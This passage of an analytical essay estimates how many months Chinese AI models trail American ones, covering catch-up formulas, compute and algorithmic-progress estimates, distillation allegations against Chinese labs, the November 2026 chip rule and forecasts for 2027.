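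The recipe therefore worked for another team, but the paper had left out details that accounted for about 17 points, and that team, though experienced, needed roughly two months to work out its own solutions. DAPO then published its code and data, so the next team could start from a score of 50%.

Another Berkeley project, DeepScaleR, spent about $4,500 to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 29% to 43%. It is often cited as a cheap reproduction, but it didn't start from scratch, because DeepSeek had already trained that model on R1's answers.

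The choice of base model also matters. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Meta's Llama models. Some of the ability that reinforcement learning seemed to add was probably in Qwen already, and a team with a different base model might have gained much less from the same method.

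### The catch-up formula

Suppose the leader reaches some level of capability with a training run of C operations. If algorithmic efficiency grows g-fold a year, the same level will take only C/g^t operations after t years. A follower whose training run is k times smaller can afford C/k operations, so it catches up when g^t = k. That gives

t = ln(k) / ln(g)

The table shows the resulting lag in months.

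| Follower's compute | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-half | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| one-third | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| one-tenth | 25 | 15 | 9 |

A follower's lag in time grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's compute to its own, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is only about twice as far behind as one with a third.

The formula assumes that both sides use their compute equally well and that new methods reach both at once. If methods reach the follower d years late, its lag becomes d + ln(k)/ln(g), so each month that methods stay secret adds a month to the lag. Here k is the compute used in the leader's original run divided by the compute used in the follower's later run. A follower that obtains more chips in the meantime therefore has a smaller k and catches up sooner.

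The middle column uses the central estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. The researchers estimated how much capability rises with compute alone from three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe in several sizes. They attributed the rest of the rise at the frontier to better algorithms and converted it into an equivalent saving in compute.

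The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on which Llama family the researchers used. The first two families give savings of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. The full range is from one, meaning no progress, to 50. At 50-fold a year, a tenfold deficit would last seven months.

### Testing the formula

The table below uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute to compare the formula, with g = 6, against the record. V4 Pro is the first Chinese model to match GPT-5 that has a usable compute figure, though at least one other Chinese model matched GPT-5 earlier.

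| American model | Chinese model at about the same level | k | Lag by the formula, in months | Actual lag, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Qwen2-72B | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B | 3.5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1, updated | 8 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 13 | 8.5 |

The formula works well for GPT-4 but gives lags that are much too long for the other three models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is partly a special case, because o1 had reached its level two months earlier. Counting from o1 gives a lag of just over five months, still far below 14.

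xAI's Grok 4 is the most extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, about 120 times as many as DeepSeek-V3.2. The formula predicts a lag of 32 months, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within a point of Grok 4 less than five months after it. The most likely explanation is that xAI used far more compute than it needed, since OpenAI's o3 had already reached about the same score. The formula is unreliable when it starts from the compute of a model that was trained inefficiently.

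Followers may also improve faster than sixfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes how quickly better algorithms raise the frontier from how quickly the compute needed to match an old result falls. The second rate can be higher because a follower knows what is possible and can use data generated by existing models.

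To estimate the catch-up rate, the author grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on Artificial Analysis's index. For each score level, they fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The weighted average was a 60-fold reduction in compute a year, and the median was 16-fold. The author's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

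A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the high estimates. The author removed both, which lowered the average to 44× per year and left the median at 16×. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable, because the estimates for individual score levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000×. Newer models may also be better tuned to tests, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Even so, the critic forecast that the compute needed to reach one score level would fall 13-fold over the following year, which is much closer to the median of 16× than to the 3× found in earlier research.

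If the compute needed for a given capability fell 20-fold a year, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would be about eight months behind. At 60-fold, it would be about six months behind. Both lags fit China's record much better than 13 months does, but several of the same Chinese models probably helped produce the estimate, so the match isn't independent confirmation. The high catch-up rate also includes any gains from distillation, so the formula doesn't separate out how much a follower would achieve with published methods alone.

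### Kaplan's figures

Alternatively, American models may have taken less compute than outsiders thought. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to similar data from OpenAI, he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

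According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. V4 Pro took about 10^25, at least a tenth as much as these models. If the true ratio was closer to a third, the formula would give a lag of seven months even at g = 6.

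In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, however, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, could have used more compute. He guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5. A developer that could use only as much compute as V4 Pro would then have a 30-fold deficit, which would take almost two years to close at g = 6.

Kaplan's claim is stronger than the Rosetta Stone results but points in the same direction. Rosetta Stone found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on its scale, and that better algorithms would have produced about 0.3 units, just over half, with no increase in compute. Anthropic has an interest in how regulators use compute figures, since it wants them to lower the threshold for safety rules from 10^26 operations to 10^25. But its figures describe its own models, which it knows better than any outside estimator does.

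Kaplan's data also show how much a developer can gain without a better base model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. A follower with a base model as good as GPT-4o's could therefore, in principle, gain 22 points through later training, but that training can be expensive and the follower would have to find enough suitable problems.

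### Whether progress requires large experiments

Some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Gundlach and colleagues, reports that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, has a larger advantage over its predecessor at greater scale. A follower that trains smaller models would therefore benefit less from the same published method.

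Methods that save more compute at larger scales probably put a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute at only a modest disadvantage. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of four at 10^25. If the saving grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute, a follower at 10^24 still gets a threefold saving. At g = 6, the difference between a threefold and a fourfold saving is worth less than two months.

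Discovering new methods is a bigger problem. Researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and some ideas fail only in large tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A follower with equally good researchers but a tenth of the leader's research compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's speed. If it had to discover everything itself, its efficiency would grow 1.9-fold a year instead of sixfold, and it would take more than three and a half years to overcome a tenfold deficit in training compute. These estimates depend on exponents that one modeller chose. But Chinese companies have been only months behind, which suggests that much of their progress comes from methods or data that others have already paid to develop.

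Compute therefore gives the leader a bigger advantage in research than in copying. Kaplan similarly thinks a developer could stay at the frontier with single training runs below 10^26 operations, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all require it.

### If companies stop publishing

Leading American companies already reveal little about how they train their models. Kaplan notes that they rarely share even loss curves, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public can't see what happens inside these companies. Epoch AI's May 2026 table has no compute estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3 Pro. It does have estimates for open-weight Chinese models such as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, about which outsiders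 have much more information.

This secrecy may explain part of the lag, but it hasn't stopped Chinese companies from catching up. They publish much of their own work, so each can build on what the others discover. Developers can also learn from a rival's loss curve, even if it doesn't reveal any methods. Anthropic's shows much faster improvement in 2026 than in the previous two years, so other developers can infer that large gains in pretraining are still possible.

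Some Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a service in September 2025, but this withheld little capability at the time, because the model scored 144.9 on the ECI, about a point less than an open-weight Qwen3 model from July. Alibaba also kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed in March 2026, but Moonshot released the stronger Kimi K2.6 with open weights 20 days later.

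By late October 2026, the difference had grown much larger, and Moonshot's closed Kimi K3.1 Pro was well ahead of every open-weight model. This gap mainly hurts companies that adapt other developers' models.

Chinese companies that train their own models would suffer more if their competitors also stopped publishing papers. A company with enough chips can train its own weights from a good description of a method. A company that has only the weights can learn the model's design, but not the data, the failed experiments or most of the training procedure.

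## How much of the catching up comes from distillation

A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. American officials say this is the main reason Chinese models are now so close to American ones. Distillation may well have shortened China's lag by a few months, but the evidence that it is the main reason is weak. China's lag had already fallen from 15 months to about four by September 2024, before most of the distillation that American companies and agencies have described.

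### How distillation works

The term originally had a narrower meaning, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. In 2015 it meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible output. For a language model, the outputs are possible next tokens. If the teacher gives token i the probability q(i) and the student gives it p(i), training reduces

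loss = −Σ q(i) × log p(i)

Someone who uses a closed model through its developer's service usually sees only the text, not the probabilities. The student then learns to predict what the teacher wrote, so q is 1 for the token the teacher chose and 0 for all the others. The work has four steps:

1. Choose questions in the field where the student needs to improve.
2. Collect the teacher's answers or worked solutions.
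3. Filter them. A program can throw out wrong answers to mathematics problems, while essays need a person or another model to grade them.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers, token by token.

What the student learns depends on what the developer collects. The final answer to a contest problem may be a single number, which teaches the student almost nothing about how to solve the problem. A *reasoning trace*, the text in which a model works through a problem, can run to thousands of tokens and includes false starts and corrections. A record of an agent at work contains each command, its result and what the agent did next, so the student can learn when to run a test or abandon an approach.

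Developers also use strong models to write training tasks or to grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. People often call this distillation too, although the student isn't imitating the teacher's answers.

### What a student can learn from its teacher

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to distil OpenAI's reasoning models. The team, mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, collected olympiad-level mathematics problems and kept those with numerical answers. It trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B first on detailed versions of existing solutions, then on tens of thousands of reasoning traces from OpenAI's models.

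The student solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. The paper's subtitle says the student surpassed o1-preview, but it did so by only one problem. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) also points out that the teacher was o1-mini, which the student didn't come close to matching.

In a side experiment, distillation gave the student model a way of working, but no new knowledge and none of the teacher's safeguards. The team wanted to test whether mathematical reasoning would help with other subjects, so it selected about 5,000 of the distilled answers, added Chinese translations and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a general Qwen model. Experts rated that model's answers to 100 planning questions higher than before, by 6 points out of 100 on one half of the set and 10 on the other. Its scores on three tests of factual knowledge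 fell slightly or moderately, partly because it invented search results, and its score on one of three safety tests dropped from 92% to 86.5%.

In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reports that a small model improved far more when trained on a stronger model's outputs than through reinforcement learning alone. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on the AIME after reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on examples produced with R1, still below R1's own 79.8%.

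A student model trained only to imitate its teacher can't get much better than the teacher, because a perfect imitator would also copy the teacher's mistakes. Filtering out wrong answers loosens this limit a little. If the teacher solves a problem half the time and a program removes the failed attempts, the student trains only on correct solutions and may become more reliable than the teacher. But filtering doesn't help with problems the teacher never solves, because there are no correct solutions to train on.

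A student model can go further if it is then trained in other ways. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) describes a stronger model's data as an efficient way to give a model its first reasoning skills. The model can then learn from harder problems through reinforcement learning, which needs some successful attempts to reward. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has only a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If distillation raises the 1% to 20%, the 15% rises to 97%.

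Kimi K3 may have overtaken a model it was trained on in some fields. The US government says Moonshot AI trained it partly on Claude Fable 5, yet by scaling01's count, Kimi K3 did better than Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot published. Moonshot chose those tests, but Kimi K3 also led Fable 5 in Arena's independent ranking of web pages. Copying Fable 5 can't by itself explain either result.

### How common it is in China

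The Shanghai experiment appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored it, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan reported training a smaller model on GPT-4o's plans for dividing programming work among agents.

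Distillation is appealing partly because the answer to one expensive query can be used many times. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team can ask an American model a hard question once, keep the answer and train its own system on it. Reuters found that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but that its documents contain no instructions for companies to distil American models.

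These examples show that the practice is common, but they are weak evidence about the lag at the frontier. They mostly involve small or specialised student models, and the teacher models were often old. GPT-4o had been out for 21 months when the Meituan paper appeared, and several Chinese models were already much better than it.

### The American allegations

The allegations of distillation by leading Chinese developers come mainly from American companies and the US government. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House of Representatives that DeepSeek had persistently tried to distil its models, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*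 (2026). In September, Anthropic gave much higher figures and accused other companies as well, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Published in | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | not given | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | not given | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | not given | over 13 million |
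| Alibaba | September 2026 | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | September 2026 | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September 2026 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they can't be used to rank the companies by exchanges per day. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks average about 860,000 a day, more than three times Moonshot's daily average.

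DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in the main supervised stage of R1's training. The 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February statement equal less than a fifth of that number, while Alibaba's 151 million are almost 190 times as many. But an exchange isn't equivalent to a training example, because a single agent task can take dozens of exchanges and developers discard many answers. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up data it had already collected.

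Distilled data also can't replace the most expensive stage of training. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 150 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4 Pro. But the exchanges could replace much of the costly work of producing good examples for the later stages.

The US government has gone further than Anthropic. In an April memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House official Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai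 of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

The advisory supports this conclusion only by pointing to the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. It doesn't compare them with the rest of the companies' research, and at least one of its details conflicts with the models' release dates. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5, came out after R1. DeepSeek may have used some of those eight for later updates, but not for the original R1, which drew so much attention in January 2025.

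The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, so the data could have affected only the last stages of training.

### The Chinese replies and the law

American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. According to AsiaOne, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official said the Chinese side was open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments.

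China's public response to the September advisory was harsher. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic itself calls it legitimate, but that doesn't answer the more specific charge that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to distil models without permission.

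Distillation isn't in itself illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. Huang and colleagues cite OpenAI's terms as their reason for not publishing everything from their project. A company that breaks such terms breaches its contract, but a Chinese specialist told Caixin Global that American companies have preferred lobbying to lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June, in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that American export controls don't cover it either. Fraud and the use of stolen payment details are crimes whether or not they are used for distillation.

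American companies also disagree about new restrictions. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed an open letter asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. All five have commercial reasons to favour open models or wide demand for chips, just as OpenAI and Anthropic have reasons to want protection from cheaper competitors.

### Main cause or one of several

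An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren, who works on AI models, also thinks distillation is far from the main cause of Chinese progress.

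The most specific estimate comes from Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that he put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. On these figures, distillation has halved the lag. Chhabra didn't explain how he arrived at the 12-to-18-month figure.

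As a rough comparison, the catch-up formula put V4 Pro's lag behind GPT-5 at 13 months, four and a half months longer than the actual lag. If distillation explains the difference, Chhabra's estimate would be in the right range. But faster progress in methods or smaller American training runs could also explain it.

The timing of China's progress counts against distillation as the main cause. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B matched GPT-4o in September 2024, only four months after GPT-4o's release, and the American agencies date the start of the distillation campaigns to late 2024. The alleged volume has since grown from 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February statement to about 190 million in its September statement, but China's average lag grew by about two months between 2025 and 2026. Most of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges came after the release of Qwen3.7-Max, its best model of that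 spring, so they can't have helped to train it.

This argument has limits. The agencies say distillation dates from "at least" late 2024, so it may have started earlier, and Huang and colleagues list training sets that researchers had built from GPT-3.5's answers in 2023. Anthropic may simply have become better at detecting distillation. The lag might also have grown even more in 2026 without distillation.

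Models trained without another model's answers would be better evidence of how much distillation contributes. R1-Zero comes close, because DeepSeek taught it to reason using only automatic checks of its output, without copying o1's reasoning traces. But R1-Zero started from V3, whose training text may have included American models' answers, whether DeepSeek collected them or they were already on the web. A cleaner test would need a strong base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT, but the leading Chinese models were all trained on newer text.

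*Results on private and new tests* have been less helpful. In *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, gleech compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME. In one set of results, Chinese models' scores fell by 19.4% and Western models' by 15.6%. In another, the drops were almost the same, at 11.2% and 10.8%. Chinese models also lag further behind on private benchmarks, but that isn't a sign of distillation, because a student model that learned good reasoning from its teacher might do well on a private test.

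A developer could answer much of this question by training two copies of one base model, one with data from a teacher model and one without, and running both on the same private tests. Anthropic says its experiments found significant gains in coding, agent work and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It hasn't published the size of the gains, and knowing the size wouldn't show how much the companies could have achieved by putting the same effort into something else.

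*Progress after developers lose access* may be the most useful evidence, but there is very little of it yet. Anthropic says Z.ai stopped trying to learn cyber skills from Fable 5 because the model's safeguards spoiled the results, although Z.ai then turned to other American models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an anonymous source who blames such safeguards for part of the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, built on an existing model.

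Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off from distillation would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot more than large ones with plenty of their own data. Anthropic's figures cast some doubt on the second prediction, because they show that Alibaba, one of the largest companies, is by far the heaviest user of distillation.

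Cutting off access to closed models won't perfectly test how much of the catching up comes from distillation, because developers now distill from open-weight models too. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects this to become more common. The American company Thinking Machines used answers from Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, in the later training of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. If Kimi K2.5 was itself distilled from Claude, Inkling may have gained some of Claude's skills without Thinking Machines using Claude. A Chinese company that loses access to American models could benefit in the same way from another Chinese company's open-weight model.

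The United States also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres on November 19, 2026, just as the safeguards against distillation were starting to work. If Chinese releases slow over the next year, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the safeguards and how much from the chip restrictions.

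## How to project a lag forward

A forecast of China's lag has to account for how fast each side is improving, how much computing power and outside help Chinese companies can get, and when they release their next models. If nothing else changed, the lag would probably stay near its current six months or grow slowly. Given the American measures of late 2026, eight months is a better guess for mid-2027, with a plausible range of six to 11.

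### How speed and release dates change the lag

If both sides improve steadily, the lag changes at this rate:

change in lag per month = 1 − (follower's speed / leader's speed)

Both speeds are in points per month. A follower that improves at the same speed as the leader stays the same number of months behind, whatever that speed is. A follower that improves at 80% of the leader's speed falls another 0.2 months behind each month, or 2.4 months a year.

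The leader's speed here again means its speed when it passed the follower's current scores. If the lag is six months, an American speed-up today would widen the score gap immediately but wouldn't lengthen the lag for about six months.

The two speeds also affect each other. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish China's homegrown capabilities, built on its own chips, talent and data, from those it gets from the US through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The more China relies on American models, the more an American slowdown would slow China too. Someone deciding whether the US can safely slow down therefore can't just subtract the length of the pause from today's lag.

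Release dates matter because the lag keeps growing until the next release. If Moonshot were China's only developer and waited six months after Kimi K3 to release another model, the lag would rise from 4.4 months to a peak of 10.4. If it waited a year, the peak would be 16.4 months. In practice, other companies' releases keep the national peak much lower. A forecast should still specify whether it is for a particular day or an average over several months.

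### Why trend lines seem to disagree

Some people read the straight lines in CAISI's May 2026 evaluation as a sign that China was falling further behind. In July, UK AISI found that open-weight models had moved closer to closed ones on cyber tasks. Both can be true, because the two studies measured different things.

When the lines on CAISI's chart move apart vertically, the score gap is growing, but the lag may not be. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 199 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and 460 points behind GPT-5.5, from April. Using the newer American model more than doubles the score gap but doesn't change V4 Pro's lag, which depends on the release date of the model it matched, GPT-5.

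CAISI's lines also ended before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out. Each line runs through only a few record-setting models, so one more release can noticeably change its slope. CAISI compared countries across five fields, while UK AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones in a single field. UK AISI's result didn't show how long open-weight models would take to match the jump in cyber ability of April 2026.

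A later analysis suggests that the narrowing may not have continued. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on UK AISI's short cyber tasks. The tests differ, so the comparison is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

Estimates of the leader's speed can also go out of date quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied increase in task length over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Newer models then exceeded the earlier projections.

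A simple precaution is to fit the trend with and without each side's latest model. If the lag grows in one fit and shrinks in the other, the data don't support a forecast in either direction.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese companies have been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting computing power in other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, that it says should stop companies from using such remote access to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

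Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) puts the limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed DeepSeek achieved when it trained V3, 750 chips would need about 15 months for the main training of V4 Pro. The limit therefore allows experiments but is too low for training a flagship model in a reasonable time. Companies can't avoid the limit by connecting several smaller sites, because linked data centres count as one.

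According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already exceed the rule's limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chip exports. BIS is taking public comments until January 19, so the terms could still change.

Chinese companies were already behind schedule. The Business Times reported on November 26 that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, that month. One source blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

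Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then come out in mid-2027, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The same piece cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. The News International reports that Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

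These accounts come largely from anonymous insiders, and a company that is running late may prefer to blame the US government. Companies can also find substitutes. Moonshot reportedly began to distil Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

### What the delays could do to the lag

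A delay of two to four months to GLM-5.5 would add the same amount to Z.ai's lag. China's lag would grow only if no other Chinese company released an equally good model in the meantime. Since the record for the best Chinese model has usually passed from one company to another, the delay alone is a poor reason to expect a longer national lag.

Moonshot's warning is more serious if it applies to other companies too. Suppose every Chinese developer takes twice as long between releases and each new model brings the same improvement as before. Chinese progress would then run at half its former speed, and the lag would grow by half a month every month. Assuming the same improvement per release is pessimistic, because a model that comes out after a year can include a year's worth of better methods. If the improvement per release also doubled, average progress wouldn't slow, but the lag would reach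 a higher peak before each release.

Losing access to American models' answers could separately add to the lag. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that a complete cut-off would lengthen their lag from between three and six months to nine months, according to The News International. The newspaper doesn't explain how they reached that figure.

The table starts from a lag of six months on December 5, 2026 and assumes that American companies keep to their recent pace. The slowdown in the last two rows begins on February 17, 2027, when the 90 days end.

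| Assumption | Lag in months, end of June 2027 | Lag in months, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies keep pace | 6 | 6 |
| They lose distillation, which adds three months | 9 | 9 |
| They improve at half their former speed | 8 | 11 |
| They lose distillation and improve at half speed | 11 | 14 |

The starting figure could be wrong by three months in either direction, which would shift every number in the table by the same amount.

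The catch-up formula gives a similar estimate, that a follower losing half its training compute falls about three to five months further behind. It is unclear how much compute Chinese developers will lose, which depends on how much of their training they do abroad, how many licences BIS grants and how quickly they can replace the chips at home.

For mid-2027, the top row requires the American measures to have no effect, and the bottom row requires every leading Chinese company to lose both its overseas chips and its access to American models. Neither seems likely. An estimate of eight months lies between the two and allows for partial substitutes, such as the models Moonshot is now using. The release dates of GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will help to narrow the range. If GLM-5.5 comes out by January and Kimi K4 soon afterwards, the half-speed assumption will look much too pessimistic. If neither is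 out by the summer and no other company's model has taken their place, it will look about right.

### Forecasts of a match with Mythos or Fable

Forecasts are easier to check when they name a model and a date. In April 2026, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks, estimated when an open-source model would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Their average estimate was December 15, 2026, and their 90% range spanned two years, from May 2026 to May 2028.

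That date was still ten days away on December 5. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in late July, didn't settle the forecast early. It scored almost four points below scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview on the ECI and was well behind the leading American models on cyber tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a stronger candidate, but it would count only if it were open-weight. Moonshot hadn't published its weights by late October, though EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) described it as open-weight on December 4.

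EconoTimes also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model on one index. The lag would be three months if no earlier American model had reached that level. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's index.

Sentinel later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI, which it treated as the level of Claude Fable 5, by March 2027. The forecasters probably hadn't become more pessimistic since April. If their April date meant roughly even odds by mid-December, a 73% chance by March is consistent with it. The questions also differ, because a closed Chinese model would count only for the later one and an open American model only for the earlier one.

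No Chinese model had scored 160 in the September edition of the index, but Kimi K3 was less than three points short. At the Chinese record's recent pace of 15.4 points a year, a Chinese model would have reached 160 in September 2026 and matched Fable 5's 162.5 by mid-November. Sentinel's 73% therefore implies a good chance that this pace will slow. One of its forecasters, replying to the reader, gave a shortage of chips as the reason.

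This forecast is somewhat fragile because it depends on an exact threshold. An existing Chinese model could cross 160 when Epoch AI recalculates its scores.

Fortune reported a forecast that no Chinese model would match Fable 5 until early 2027. Kimi K3 didn't disprove that forecast either, because it was still five points behind Fable 5 on the ECI.

Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November 2026, is a better test of the new restrictions because Chinese companies will do most of their catching up to it after the rule takes full effect. If the Chinese record keeps rising at 15.4 points a year, it will come within a point of Fable 5.2 in late July 2027, a lag of about eight and a half months. If that rate halves in mid-February, it will get there at the end of December, after more than 13 months. Even the shorter lag exceeds the current one because Fable 5.2 was well above the American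 trend. Both dates are rough, since the 174 comes from a newer edition of the index than Kimi K3's score.

### Whether automated research would extend the lead

All these projections assume that people continue to set the pace of research. If AI systems take over more of the work, the lag might grow, because the leader has the best systems and the most chips to run them on.

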